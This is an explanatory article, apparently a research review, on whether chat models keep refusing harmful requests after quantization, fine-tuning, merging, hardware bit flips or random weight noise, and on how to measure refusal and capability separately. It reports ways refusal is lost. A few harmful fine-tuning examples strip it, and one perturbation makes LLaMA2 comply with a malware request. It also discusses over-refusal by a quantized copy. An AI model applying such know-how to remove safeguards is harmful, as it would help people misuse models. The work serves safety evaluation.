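# Parameter Robustness and Safety Robustness: Testing Whether a Language Model Still Refuses After Its Weights Are Perturbed

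## What can survive when a model's weights change

A language model consists of a fixed program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, the program uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Two models of the same design differ only in the values of their weights, so a model's ability to write grammatically, do algebra and refuse harmful requests depends on those values. If they change slightly, the model may behave as before, or it may lose some abilities and keep others. A chat model may stop refusing while still writing well and solving problems, or it may keep refusing but become useless for anything else, so refusal and general ability have to be tested separately. Most of the evidence comes from preprints on open models with 1 to 13 billion weights, so applying it to larger models involves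 some guesswork.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model on web-scale text, which teaches it to continue whatever text it receives, harmful or not. They then train it to follow instructions and to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* that, as part of being harmless, the model learns to refuse harmful instructions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) describes one common method, training on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals. Other methods collect people's preferences between alternative replies and adjust the weights to make the preferred replies more likely.

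*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the weight adjustments at this stage as relatively small and targeted. If a small change installed refusal, a small change might also remove it. This concern justifies testing but doesn't show that refusal is fragile, because a model has billions of weights and a random change will almost never move them in the direction that undoes the training.

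Refusal also seems to depend on some weights more than others. In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers used two pairs of models and copied blocks of weights from the safety-trained model in each pair into its counterpart without safety training. Copying a well-chosen subset of the feed-forward blocks (the layers that process each token separately) balanced safety and usefulness better than copying all of them, and adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal. If a behaviour depends on a few parts of the model and on how they interact, damage to those parts could remove it while the rest of the model still works. Other work has found that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply, although the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming that all safety-trained models share this weakness.

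### How weights change after the evaluation

Users often run a model whose weights differ from the ones an evaluator tested. If θ denotes the trained weights and δ denotes the perturbation, meaning any later change to those weights, then the deployed model runs on θ + δ.

Quantization is the most common source of δ. It stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and adds a fixed rounding error to every weight. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies about a quarter of the original's size, often made by a third party with a single command. People usually check that the copy is still capable but assume, without testing, that it still refuses what the original refused.

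Fine-tuning continues training on new data, usually to suit the model to a particular job. Here δ is a directed change, because training adjusts the weights to produce a particular effect. Peng and colleagues found that just ten harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals from LLaMA2-7B-chat, an open chat model from Meta. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. In the block-copying experiments, mixtures with more safety-trained weights did not always refuse more. Block copying is not merging, but this result is some reason for caution about merging.

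Hardware can also change weights by accident. Radiation, voltage noise or an ageing chip may flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that such faults can alter a program's results without visible warning. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) list typical rates per bit: 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for error-corrected memory in data centres, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for on-chip memory at reduced voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, or 112 billion bits, those rates mean about one flip at most in the data centre, roughly a thousand to eleven thousand at reduced voltage, and roughly a hundred thousand to a million under radiation.

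Wen and colleagues injected flips at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and sorted the corrupted answers by type. On competition mathematics, the corrupted answers at the lowest rates were mostly grammatical text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates the models began to mix languages or stop early, and at still higher rates they produced strings of malformed tokens. The change was abrupt on programming tasks, where malformed tokens made up all the corrupted outputs beyond a rate of 10⁻⁹. Neither benchmark contains harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that still writes grammatically but reasons badly would refuse them.

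### Parameter robustness and safety robustness

People often call a model "robust" and leave it at that. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that the word needs four things to go with it: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance for how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D with tolerance α when

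d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and do(M = m) means that somebody sets the modifier to m. Without a stated range of situations, they observe, the concept is hard to put to practical use.

In a perturbation test the weights are always the modifier, which leaves three things to state: a score, a tolerance and a set of perturbations. Let D now be a set of perturbations δ, and let F(θ) be a score for function, such as accuracy on a benchmark. A model has **parameter robustness** over D with tolerance ε if

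F(θ) − F(θ + δ) ≤ ε for every δ in D.

For refusal the usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which the model's reply counts as unsafe or as not refusing. Lower is safer. Write A(θ) for it. A model has **safety robustness** over D with tolerance ε if

A(θ + δ) − A(θ) ≤ ε for every δ in D.

The two tolerances need not be equal, and the scores come from different prompts.

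"Every δ in D" is a demanding condition. Nobody can try every possible noise pattern, so a tester who uses random noise replaces the set with a probability distribution and makes a weaker claim. One version is about the average change. Liu and colleagues define a robustness gap of this kind,

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ),

where v is standard Gaussian noise, ρ sets its scale, E is the average over draws and f is the loss, the quantity that their safety training minimizes. Another version is about probability: the ASR rises by no more than ε in at least, say, 95% of draws. The difference matters to anyone who deploys a single perturbed model, because a small average rise can hide a few draws in which refusal collapses.

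The same kind of measure works for function. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), which studies weight noise in analog computing hardware, uses a performance metric to define a model's degradation at noise level σ. Smaller values mean greater robustness. The benchmarks cover grade-school math and physical common sense, so a model could do very well by this measure and still comply with every harmful request.

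The claim "This model is robust to 4-bit quantization" names the perturbation only loosely and omits the score and the tolerance. Kaya specified all three in one test. He gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open chat model, and its default 4-bit copy 562 harmful requests, wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each, and compared how often the two models went on to produce harmful content. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −3.0 to +3.0 percentage points, within his tolerance of five points either way, so by that standard the copy matched the original. But on a separate set of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusal), with no reply started for it, the same copy complied 10.3 points less often than the original, a difference larger than his tolerance.

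That drop of 10.3 points also shows a weakness in the one-sided definition of safety robustness, under which any fall in ASR counts as a pass. In an exploratory comparison, Kaya found that the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. This over-refusal means the copy had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Freiesleben and Grote's distance counts movement in either direction, which suits a tester who wants to know whether the copy behaves like the original. A tester who only wants to know whether the copy has become more dangerous can keep the one-sided definition, provided they score over-refusal separately.

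### Four joint outcomes

With one threshold for function and one for refusal, a perturbed model lands in one of four places.

| | Still refuses harmful requests | No longer refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| **Still works** | Behaves as the evaluated model did | Capable, with its safeguard gone |
| **No longer works** | Looks safe on a refusal test, but is of little use | Broken, often visibly |

The dangerous outcome is a model that still works but no longer refuses. It can competently help a person with harmful aims, while other users see nothing wrong. It will also pass a capability test, the usual check after quantization. A model that has lost both properties is a smaller worry because its users will probably notice within a few replies, though the fluent but wrong answers that Wen and colleagues describe show that a loss of function can also be hard to see.

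A model that refuses but no longer works can look safe when ASR is the only measure reported, because its ASR is low, perhaps lower than the original model's. In the extreme case, it answers every prompt with the same apology. Such a model does little harm while it stays broken, but its low ASR is not evidence that safety training survived in a usable form, since nobody would deploy it.

One measurement cannot separate the four cases. A capability score does not distinguish a working model that refuses from one that complies, and a low ASR does not distinguish a working model that refuses from a broken one that cannot answer. If the scorer only looks for refusal phrases, it also counts a broken model that outputs gibberish as fully compliant, because gibberish contains no such phrases.

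Liu and colleagues report both kinds of score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model averages 67.8% on eleven capability tasks and has an ASR of 10.7%, as judged by the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits lowers accuracy to 65.3% and raises ASR to 21.0%. Their mildest random weight noise lowers accuracy slightly more, to 64.9%, but raises ASR only to 14.7%. The quantized model therefore scored higher on capability than the noisy one but complied more often. The accuracy gap is tiny and the comparison covers only one model, so it does not establish a trend, but it does show that accuracy cannot replace a refusal test.

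### Five points on one line

Peng and colleagues published replies from a single model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, that show several of these outcomes. They drew one random direction in the space of the model's weights and scaled it so that in each layer its norm (the square root of the sum of squares, a measure of overall size) equalled the norm of that layer's weights. They then added the direction, multiplied by a factor α, to the weights. At α = 0.25 the perturbation is a quarter as large as the weights, and at α = −0.25 it is the same size with every sign reversed.

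The model received two prompts at each of five values of α. One was an arithmetic problem about the total a company spends over two years if it spends $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The other was a harmful request about malicious software.

| α | Reply to the sum | Reply to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct: $12,000 | Complies |
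| 0 (original) | Correct: $12,000 | Refuses |
| +0.25 | Calls the question unclear and does not add up the amounts | Refuses |
| +0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

On these two prompts, the model at −0.25 still works but does not refuse. At +0.25 it refuses in fluent, polite English but cannot do a sum that the original model could do easily. Both perturbations are the same size, so size alone does not determine which property is lost first.

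These replies come from two prompts and one direction, so they illustrate the outcomes but can't show how common each one is. One failed sum is also thin evidence of lost capability. Along a random direction, Peng and colleagues found that the model's score on a set of abstract algebra questions peaked at α = 0.2, close to the point where the sum went wrong here. The harmful reply at −0.25 takes the form of helpful guidelines, but the printed part is generic and would teach a reader nothing. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases would still count it as a successful attack. The model had clearly stopped refusing, but the reply doesn't show whether it could have given dangerous help. Peng and colleagues also checked fluency on 80 ordinary prompts and found that it held up except beyond about 0.4 in either direction. A model can therefore stop refusing and still be fluent if its weights change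 less than it takes to produce gibberish. In wider experiments, they found that refusal usually survives small random changes, within a region they call the safety basin.

### Refusal is one safety behaviour among several

Researchers test refusal because it is easy to elicit and fairly easy to score. Developers also train for truthfulness, which ASR does not measure. A perturbed model could refuse every harmful request in a test set and still make up facts. Harmlessness also covers more than refusal. A model can give dangerous medical advice in answer to an innocent question, and testing it only on harmful requests will not reveal this.

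Other learned traits can change too. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that quantization altered a preference for pandas that models had picked up indirectly in training. The measurement was reliable only at 8 and 4 bits. At 3 bits the base model was worse at the task, and at 2 bits it was broken, so the probability of answering "panda" was no longer good evidence of a preference. A claim that honesty survives a perturbation also needs its own test, on a model that still works well enough for the result to be meaningful.

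## Choosing the perturbation and setting its size

Anyone who adds random noise to a model has to choose which weights to change, how to draw the noise, how large to make it and how many draws to test. Papers tend to report the size as one number, called σ or α, but the same value can be mild noise in one paper and enough to break the model in another. A better common measure is the relative noise size, ‖δ‖/‖W‖, which is the norm of the perturbation δ divided by the norm of the weight matrix W it is added to.

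### Which weights to change

The choice of perturbation depends on what the tester wants to imitate. Quantization rounds the large weight matrices and usually leaves some small vectors alone. Kaya therefore perturbed the matrices that are rounded in his 4-bit copies, including the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues added noise to every parameter, which is closer to a memory fault, since a fault can affect any parameter. They also perturbed one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on safety data rose, to find the layers that matter most to refusal.

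A tester who perturbs a single layer has to state whether the noise is measured relative to that layer's norm or the whole model's. In a model with 32 layers of equal norm, noise at 20% of one layer's norm is 3.5% of the whole model's norm, because 0.2/√32 ≈ 0.035.

### Which distribution to draw from

For a matrix W of N weights, let r = ‖W‖/√N be the root-mean-square (RMS) weight, and let z be a standard Gaussian drawn separately for each weight w. The common kinds of weight noise compare as follows.

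| Noise | Change to each weight | Relative noise size |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Gaussian | σz | σ/r |
| Gaussian scaled to each matrix | σrz | σ |
| Gaussian proportional to each weight | σwz | σ |
| Random direction, normalised by layer | αrz, very nearly | α, ignoring its sign |
| Low-rank | an entry of cUVᵀ | depends on c |

Absolute noise ignores the scale of the matrix. Noise with σ = 0.004 is 40% of the RMS weight in a matrix where that weight is 0.01, but 10% in a matrix where it is 0.04. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compares absolute noise with noise proportional to each weight, measuring the critical σ at which a model's loss has risen by a fixed amount. With proportional noise, the critical σ mostly fell as the model's estimated complexity rose, as expected. With absolute noise the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights changed in size during training.

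Proportional noise has the same relative size as noise scaled to the matrix, but it changes large weights a lot and weights near zero very little. Quantization rounds all the weights in a group using the same step between levels, so a small weight can pick up as much error as a large one. Noise scaled to the matrix therefore imitates quantization more closely.

In each layer i, Peng and colleagues scaled their random Gaussian direction d by the formula

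d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖,

where θᵢ is that layer's weights. Adding αd̂ to the model, with α between −0.5 and 0.5, looks different from adding Gaussian noise but is nearly the same thing. The squares of N standard Gaussian numbers add up to about N, so ‖dᵢ‖ is about √N, and each weight changes by

α (‖θᵢ‖/√N) z = αrz.

The perturbation is approximately Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of |α| times the layer's RMS weight. The approximation is off by about 0.02% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The norm of the perturbation is exactly |α| times the norm of the layer's weights, so |α| is the relative size of the noise.

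The normalisation makes different models comparable. In some pairs of neighbouring matrices, a developer could multiply one by ten and divide the other by ten without changing what the model computes. Absolute noise would then have a tenth of its earlier effect in the first matrix and ten times its earlier effect in the second, but the effect of layer-normalised noise would stay the same.

Keeping one direction and varying α also lets the tester follow a gradual change. If the tester drew a new direction at every noise level, a difference between two levels could come from either the size or the direction. Peng and colleagues also tested planes, adding αd̂₁ + βd̂₂ for two random directions. Random directions in billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the relative size is √(α² + β²). At the corner of the plane, (0.5, 0.5), the relative size is 0.71, well above any on the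 line.

Low-rank noise is the product of two thin random matrices, U and V, with k columns each, multiplied by a constant c that sets its size. It is a natural random control for low-rank adapters, which fine-tune a model by adding a product of the same form to each weight matrix. Peng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kaya all used full-rank random noise instead.

Full-rank and rank-one noise of equal norm differ in how far they can move an input. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full-rank Gaussian noise spreads over thousands of directions, and the strongest one accounts for only about 1/32 of the norm. Rank-one noise puts the entire norm into one direction, so it can move an input along that direction about 32 times as far as the full-rank noise could move any input. A typical random input moves about equally far in both cases, so an average over prompts could miss the difference.

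### Why activation noise tests something else

Activation noise does not change the weights. Shahani, Eskandari Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the intermediate values of open models, including members of the Llama and Gemma families. Liu and colleagues set the noise to a fraction α of the activations' standard deviation. Like the α of Peng and colleagues, this α is a relative size, but it is relative to activations, so one does not convert directly into the other.

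For a single input the two kinds of noise can look identical. If a layer multiplies its input x by W, the perturbed layer computes

(W + δ)x = Wx + δx.

When δ is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the error δx is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s‖x‖. A tester could instead add that error directly to the activations.

At the next token, weight noise applies the same δ to the new input x′, and the correlation between the two errors equals the cosine of the angle between x and x′. Similar inputs therefore receive similar errors, throughout the reply and in every later conversation. Fresh activation noise, by contrast, is independent at each token. It may partly average out over a long reply, or it may change one early token and, as a result, the rest of the reply.

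Weight noise produces a different model, and a tester can check whether that model refuses a given request. Activation noise makes the original model's behavior vary between runs, so the tester can only measure how often it refuses. Quantization and merging change the weights by a fixed δ, so activation noise cannot substitute for testing those changes. It is the right test for hardware whose arithmetic varies between runs.

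### How large 4-bit rounding error is

Rounding error is a useful reference for setting the size of the noise, because many people run 4-bit copies of models. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest rounding rule. It takes a small group of weights, places 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels from the smallest weight to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. With b = 4, there are 16 levels and 15 steps between them. Kaya's default format uses groups of 64 weights.

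Suppose that the 64 weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s.

1. The gap between the smallest and the largest is about 4.7s on average.
2. One step is 4.7s/15, or about 0.31s.
3. The error is roughly uniform between minus half a step and plus half a step, so its standard deviation is the step divided by √12, or about 0.09s.

The relative noise size is therefore about 9%. With 8 bits there are 255 steps, and the same calculation gives about 0.5%.

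This estimate assumes idealised weights. Malinovskii and colleagues provide one way to check it. They rotate the weights to make them nearly Gaussian, after which a layer's squared relative error is the mean squared error of rounding a standard Gaussian number to the chosen levels. For the best possible set of 16 levels, that squared error is about 0.0095, which gives a relative error of about 9.7%. The simpler rule can have a slightly lower error because it also stores a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, which brings its storage to 4.5 bits per weight.

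Their linearity theorem allows another check. It concerns perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a reference text. If tₗ is the relative error in layer l, then for small errors

perplexity after rounding ≈ perplexity before + Σ cₗtₗ²,

where the constant cₗ depends on the layer but not on the rounding method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions were close to the measured perplexities above about 3 bits per weight and diverged below that.

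Under this law, halving the group size from 64 to 32 should cut the damage to a little over three quarters of its previous level. Groups of 32 Gaussian weights span about 4.1s, which puts the error near 8%. Kaya measured how much likelihood each copy of his three models lost on the original's own harmless replies. The loss with groups of 32 was between 68% and 75% of the loss with groups of 64, slightly less than predicted.

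Neither check uses an error norm measured on a trained model, so 9% remains an estimate. Real weights also include outliers. A single weight ten standard deviations from the mean stretches its group's range to about 12.4 standard deviations and raises the relative error in that group to about 15%. Anyone who has both copies of a model can measure the relative error of each matrix by subtracting one copy from the other and dividing the norm of the difference by the norm of the original.

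The same measurement is worth making on noisy copies, because many open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding error is about 0.15% by a similar calculation. That error is not negligible next to the 0.5% from 8-bit rounding. A tester who wants noise that small should add it at higher precision, round once at the end, and measure the resulting change.

### Why printed noise scales cannot be compared

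Peng and colleagues tested values of α up to 0.5, a relative size of 50%, which is more than five times the estimate for 4-bit rounding. They stopped there because the models broke down completely at larger values.

Liu and colleagues used σ of 1, 1.5 and 2 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe the noise as absolute, which would normally put σ in the same units as the weights, but they don't give a unit there or in their table of hyperparameters. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs weights of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, to keep its outputs on the same scale as its inputs. Noise with σ = 1 would be about 60 times as large as those weights and would destroy the model, but perplexity only rose from 8.3 to 10.4, so some unstated factor must make the noise smaller.

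The perplexities show that σ is proportional to the size of the noise. The logarithm of perplexity rises by 0.230, 0.517 and 0.918 at the three levels, a ratio of 1 to 2.24 to 3.99. These are almost exactly the squares of 1, 1.5 and 2, as expected from the linearity theorem.

That regularity allows a crude conversion from σ to relative size. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised the logarithm of perplexity by 0.087, as would weight noise at σ ≈ 0.61. If the rounding error is about 9%, and if equal damage means equal relative size, then σ = 1 is about 15% and σ = 2 about 30%. Both assumptions are shaky. The noise also changes parameters that rounding usually leaves alone, and some quantizers choose their rounding to protect perplexity. Still, on this estimate σ = 2 is milder than α = 0.5, even though the number is four times as large.

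In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added "per-tensor" Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with σ = 0.2 in one test and σ = 2.0 on the attention weights of a single layer in another. They do not state in their abstract what σ multiplies. It is unlikely to be in raw weight units, because 0.2 would be more than ten times a typical weight, yet the model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. If σ multiplies the standard deviation of each tensor (here, a weight matrix), then σ = 0.2 gives noise about 20% the size of the weights, roughly twice the estimate for 4-bit rounding. Their public companion code should show which scale they used.

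### Matching by norm or by loss of capability

Comparing two kinds of perturbation requires a rule for making them equally strong, such as giving them the same norm. Kaya computed the rounding error in each row of each matrix, then drew Gaussian noise and rescaled it row by row to the same norm. If rounding changes refusal but the noise does not, the change must come from something about the pattern of the rounding error rather than its size. Kaya refined this test with controls built from the real rounding error.

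The alternative is to adjust the noise until both models have lost the same amount of capability. The tester raises or lowers σ until the two models score the same on a chosen measure, such as loss on a reference text. This shows which of two equally useful perturbed models refuses less, which is more relevant to someone choosing between two compressed copies that both pass a capability check. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the same logic for its critical σ, fixing the rise in loss and finding the noise level that produces it.

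The increase in loss grows roughly with the square of σ, so if noise at σ has raised the loss by L and the target is L*, the next value to try is σ√(L*/L). When Kaya doubled the rounding error in two models, their likelihood losses grew nearly sixfold rather than the fourfold that a square law predicts, so the tester should check the matched model and adjust σ again.

The two rules nearly agree for plain rounding. Kaya's norm-matched controls lost about as much likelihood as the real 4-bit copies, or somewhat more. The rules can diverge for quantizers that use sample text to decide how to round, because these are designed to preserve each layer's output on realistic inputs, even if some weights move further. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that output error follows relative weight error only when the inputs to the layer are uncorrelated and equally strong in all directions.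 With AWQ, one such quantizer, Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.080 nats (natural-logarithm units) of likelihood per token, compared with 0.144 with the default method at the same 4.5 bits per weight.

Whether two perturbed models match in capability also depends on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits happened to have almost the same perplexity (13.86) as the model with weight noise at σ = 1.5 (13.89). But the quantized model averaged 56.0% accuracy on eleven tasks, compared with 62.3% for the noisy one. A tester who matches models on one measure should therefore report the other as well.

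Capability matching stops working for very small perturbations. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed likelihood by at most 0.002 nats per token, and a wide range of noise levels could match a change that small. The norm is still easy to measure at that size, but equal norms alone are weak evidence of similar effects on refusal. The linearity theorem assumes either that perplexity is at a local minimum, so that small steps in opposite directions do similar damage, or that the errors average to zero. A model's refusal rate need not be at a minimum, so a small step may raise it while the opposite step lowers it.

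### How many draws to test

A quantized file is a single perturbation, so a tester can evaluate it without random sampling. A claim about random noise requires testing several draws of the noise. Using more prompts gives a more precise measurement of one noisy model, but it doesn't show how a model with a different draw would behave.

Peng and colleagues sampled eight directions for LLaMA2-7B-chat and found that the average over three was close to the average over all eight, so they used three from then on. Their score averages safety over the whole line from −0.5 to 0.5, which smooths out much of the variation, so three draws at one fixed noise level may be less stable. Kaya used six random controls for each shift he studied and says they give only a rough picture of the distribution.

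Measuring refusal probably takes more draws than measuring capability. Badkur and Dak report that the standard deviation across random seeds was 67.6% of the mean for refusal and below 13% for capabilities. The average of three refusal draws therefore has a standard error of 39% of the mean, and it takes about twelve draws to bring that down to 20%. A capability score needs only one draw to get below 20%.

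Supporting a claim about the share of draws that pass requires even more draws. To show with 95% confidence that a model stays within tolerance in at least 95% of draws, a tester needs 59 draws without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. After six draws without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

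## Measuring whether the perturbed model still works

Testers can check whether a model still works in two broad ways. They can record the probabilities it gives to the words of an existing text, or they can have it write an answer and grade that answer. Damage to the weights can affect the two scores very differently. Users of a chat model depend on what it writes, but many of the tests that are most common and need the least compute only measure probabilities on existing text.

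### Perplexity

For a text of n tokens y₁, …, yₙ, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

At a perplexity of 8, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Measuring perplexity is quick, needs no labelled answers and detects severe damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily quantized small models, found that perplexity clearly identified the unusable copies.

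Perplexity is much less informative about mild damage than about severe damage, because gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. For example, if a model gives two tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5 each before a perturbation, and 0.25 and 1 after it, its perplexity on them is 2 both times. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) therefore recommends also reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' full probability distributions at each token and is zero only if they match.

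Common words also dominate the average. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, models with similar rises in perplexity differed twelvefold in how many rare-word definitions they lost. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks and found that those quantized with GPTQ had better perplexity than those quantized with AWQ but did worse on numerical questions.

There is also no obvious threshold for deciding whether a perturbed model still works. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weight noise at σ = 2 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity from 8.3 to 20.8, but its average accuracy on eleven tasks fell only from 67.8% to 59.9%.

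### Likelihood of reference replies

A tester can apply the same formula to replies that the original model wrote. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) proposes this for compressed models because it measures how far the compressed model has moved from the original on realistic prompts. Kaya's likelihood losses are calculated this way. His default 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a loss of 0.144 nats per token, so perplexity on the original's replies rose by about 15% (e^0.144 ≈ 1.15). The measure penalises every departure from the original, including an equally good answer in different words.

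Likelihood tests also miss how errors build up when a model generates text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes the usual procedure, called teacher forcing, in which the model scores each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, so a mistake never carries forward. In generation, each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next, and a small increase in the error rate per token can ruin a long answer. If a 200-token solution has a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token, 82% of solutions will avoid one, compared with only 13% if the chance is 1%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself.

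### Multiple choice without writing

Most multiple-choice benchmarks for open models use likelihood too. For a question x with options a₁ to aₖ, the tester computes

ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(aᵢʲ | x, aᵢ¹, …, aᵢʲ⁻¹),

where aᵢʲ is the j-th token of option i, and counts the option with the highest ℓᵢ as the model's answer. The options can be full phrases or just the letters A to D. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that the raw sum favours short options, because every extra token lowers it, so testers often divide by length.

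Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the options, not on how likely it is to write any of them. If a perturbation makes all four options a thousand times less likely, accuracy stays the same, even though the model might now write something else. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses this difference to explain why perplexity tracks accuracy well on some benchmarks and badly on others. Across compressed models, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

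A model can also answer correctly without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Guessing scores 25% on average when there are four options, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often pick the right option without being given the question. A badly damaged model might still do this often enough to score above 25%.

### Tasks the model must complete by writing

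GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. The model writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. IFEval is a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas.

Badkur and Dak used both. With noise at σ = 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 82.2% of its IFEval score but only 45.1% of its GSM8K score (p = 0.033). Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, measured the unmodified model at 79.3% on GSM8K, so keeping 45.1% of that score would mean solving about 36% of the problems.

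Arithmetic is plausibly more fragile, since one wrong digit spoils the answer. But the two benchmarks also have different score floors, because gibberish can satisfy a ban on commas but will almost never contain the right number. Some of the apparent durability of IFEval scores may come from instructions that a damaged model satisfies by accident.

A similar split appears when models are damaged in a different way. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that narrowing the feed-forward layers of two small Llama models lowered their GSM8K scores but raised their IFEval scores by 46% to 75%, so a tester who ran only IFEval would have concluded that the models had improved.

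Scores on written tests also depend on the program that extracts the answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed the extraction rule for one unmodified model, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. A perturbation that changes only how a model formats its answers could therefore look like a large loss of mathematical ability. Testers should report how often extraction fails and read some of the outputs where it fails.

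### Correcting for chance

Badkur and Dak added noise to one component of the model at a time and concluded that the scoring method affected their results more than the choice of component did. The results had initially seemed to show that different components support different abilities. As a control, they then made the model write its answers to MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. With noise at σ = 2.0 in the attention weights of layer 29, the model kept 47.4% of its original MMLU score when scored by likelihood, but only 4.4% when it wrote its answers. The scoring program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the written replies.

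The 47.4% sounds like half a working model. But a model that guessed every answer would also "keep" a good part of its score, so the tester should subtract the chance level q before comparing. If A is the original accuracy and A′ the accuracy after the perturbation, the share of above-chance performance that survives is

(A′ − q) / (A − q).

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar correction so that it can compare tests with two options and tests with three.

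Badkur and Dak's abstract does not give the model's original MMLU score, but this model usually scores in the high sixties. Taking 68%:

1. Accuracy after the noise is 0.474 × 68% = 32.2%.
2. Subtracting chance leaves 32.2 − 25 = 7.2 points.
3. The original model had 68 − 25 = 43 points above chance.
4. The surviving share is 7.2/43, or about 17%.

With an original score of 65% the answer is 15%, and with 70% it is 18%. The noisy model is close to guessing.

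Correcting the written result is harder, because an unreadable answer scores zero, whereas the likelihood method always produces a choice. We can make the two comparable by replacing every unreadable reply with a random letter. On average, a quarter of the 93.1% of replies that were unreadable would then be correct, adding 23.3 points. It is unclear from the abstract whether 4.4% is an accuracy or a share of the original score. If it is an accuracy, the total is 27.7%. If it is a share of the original 68%, the accuracy is 3.0% and the total is 26.3%. The perturbed model therefore keeps 3% to 6% of the above-chance performance, assuming that the original model scores the same in both formats.

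On this common scale, the two results are 17% and 3% to 6%, so most of the headline gap comes from the different floors. Both methods show that the model lost nearly all of its ability on MMLU. The written test also shows that the model mostly fails to give a readable answer, which would matter to a user. Of the 6.9% of replies with a readable answer, 43% to 64% were correct. This suggests that the model's writing broke down further than its knowledge did, though those may have been the easier questions.

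Liu and colleagues' appendix contains an even clearer example of how correct guesses can make a broken model's score look better than it should. Quantizing both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232, so it can hardly be writing sentences. Its average accuracy on the eleven tasks was still 31.3%, or 46% of the original score. If most of those tasks have four options and a few have two, guessing would average around 30%.

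### Better evidence that writing fails first

Layer-removal experiments support Badkur and Dak's conclusion more strongly than their MMLU example does. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU both by likelihood and by written answers. Likelihood scores fell mainly when they removed the earliest layers, whereas written scores also fell substantially when they removed middle and deep layers. A chance floor cannot explain this difference, because likelihood scores stayed near their original level in those later-layer removals instead of falling towards 25%. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning and long-range consistency, although failures to extract the written answers could produce the same pattern.

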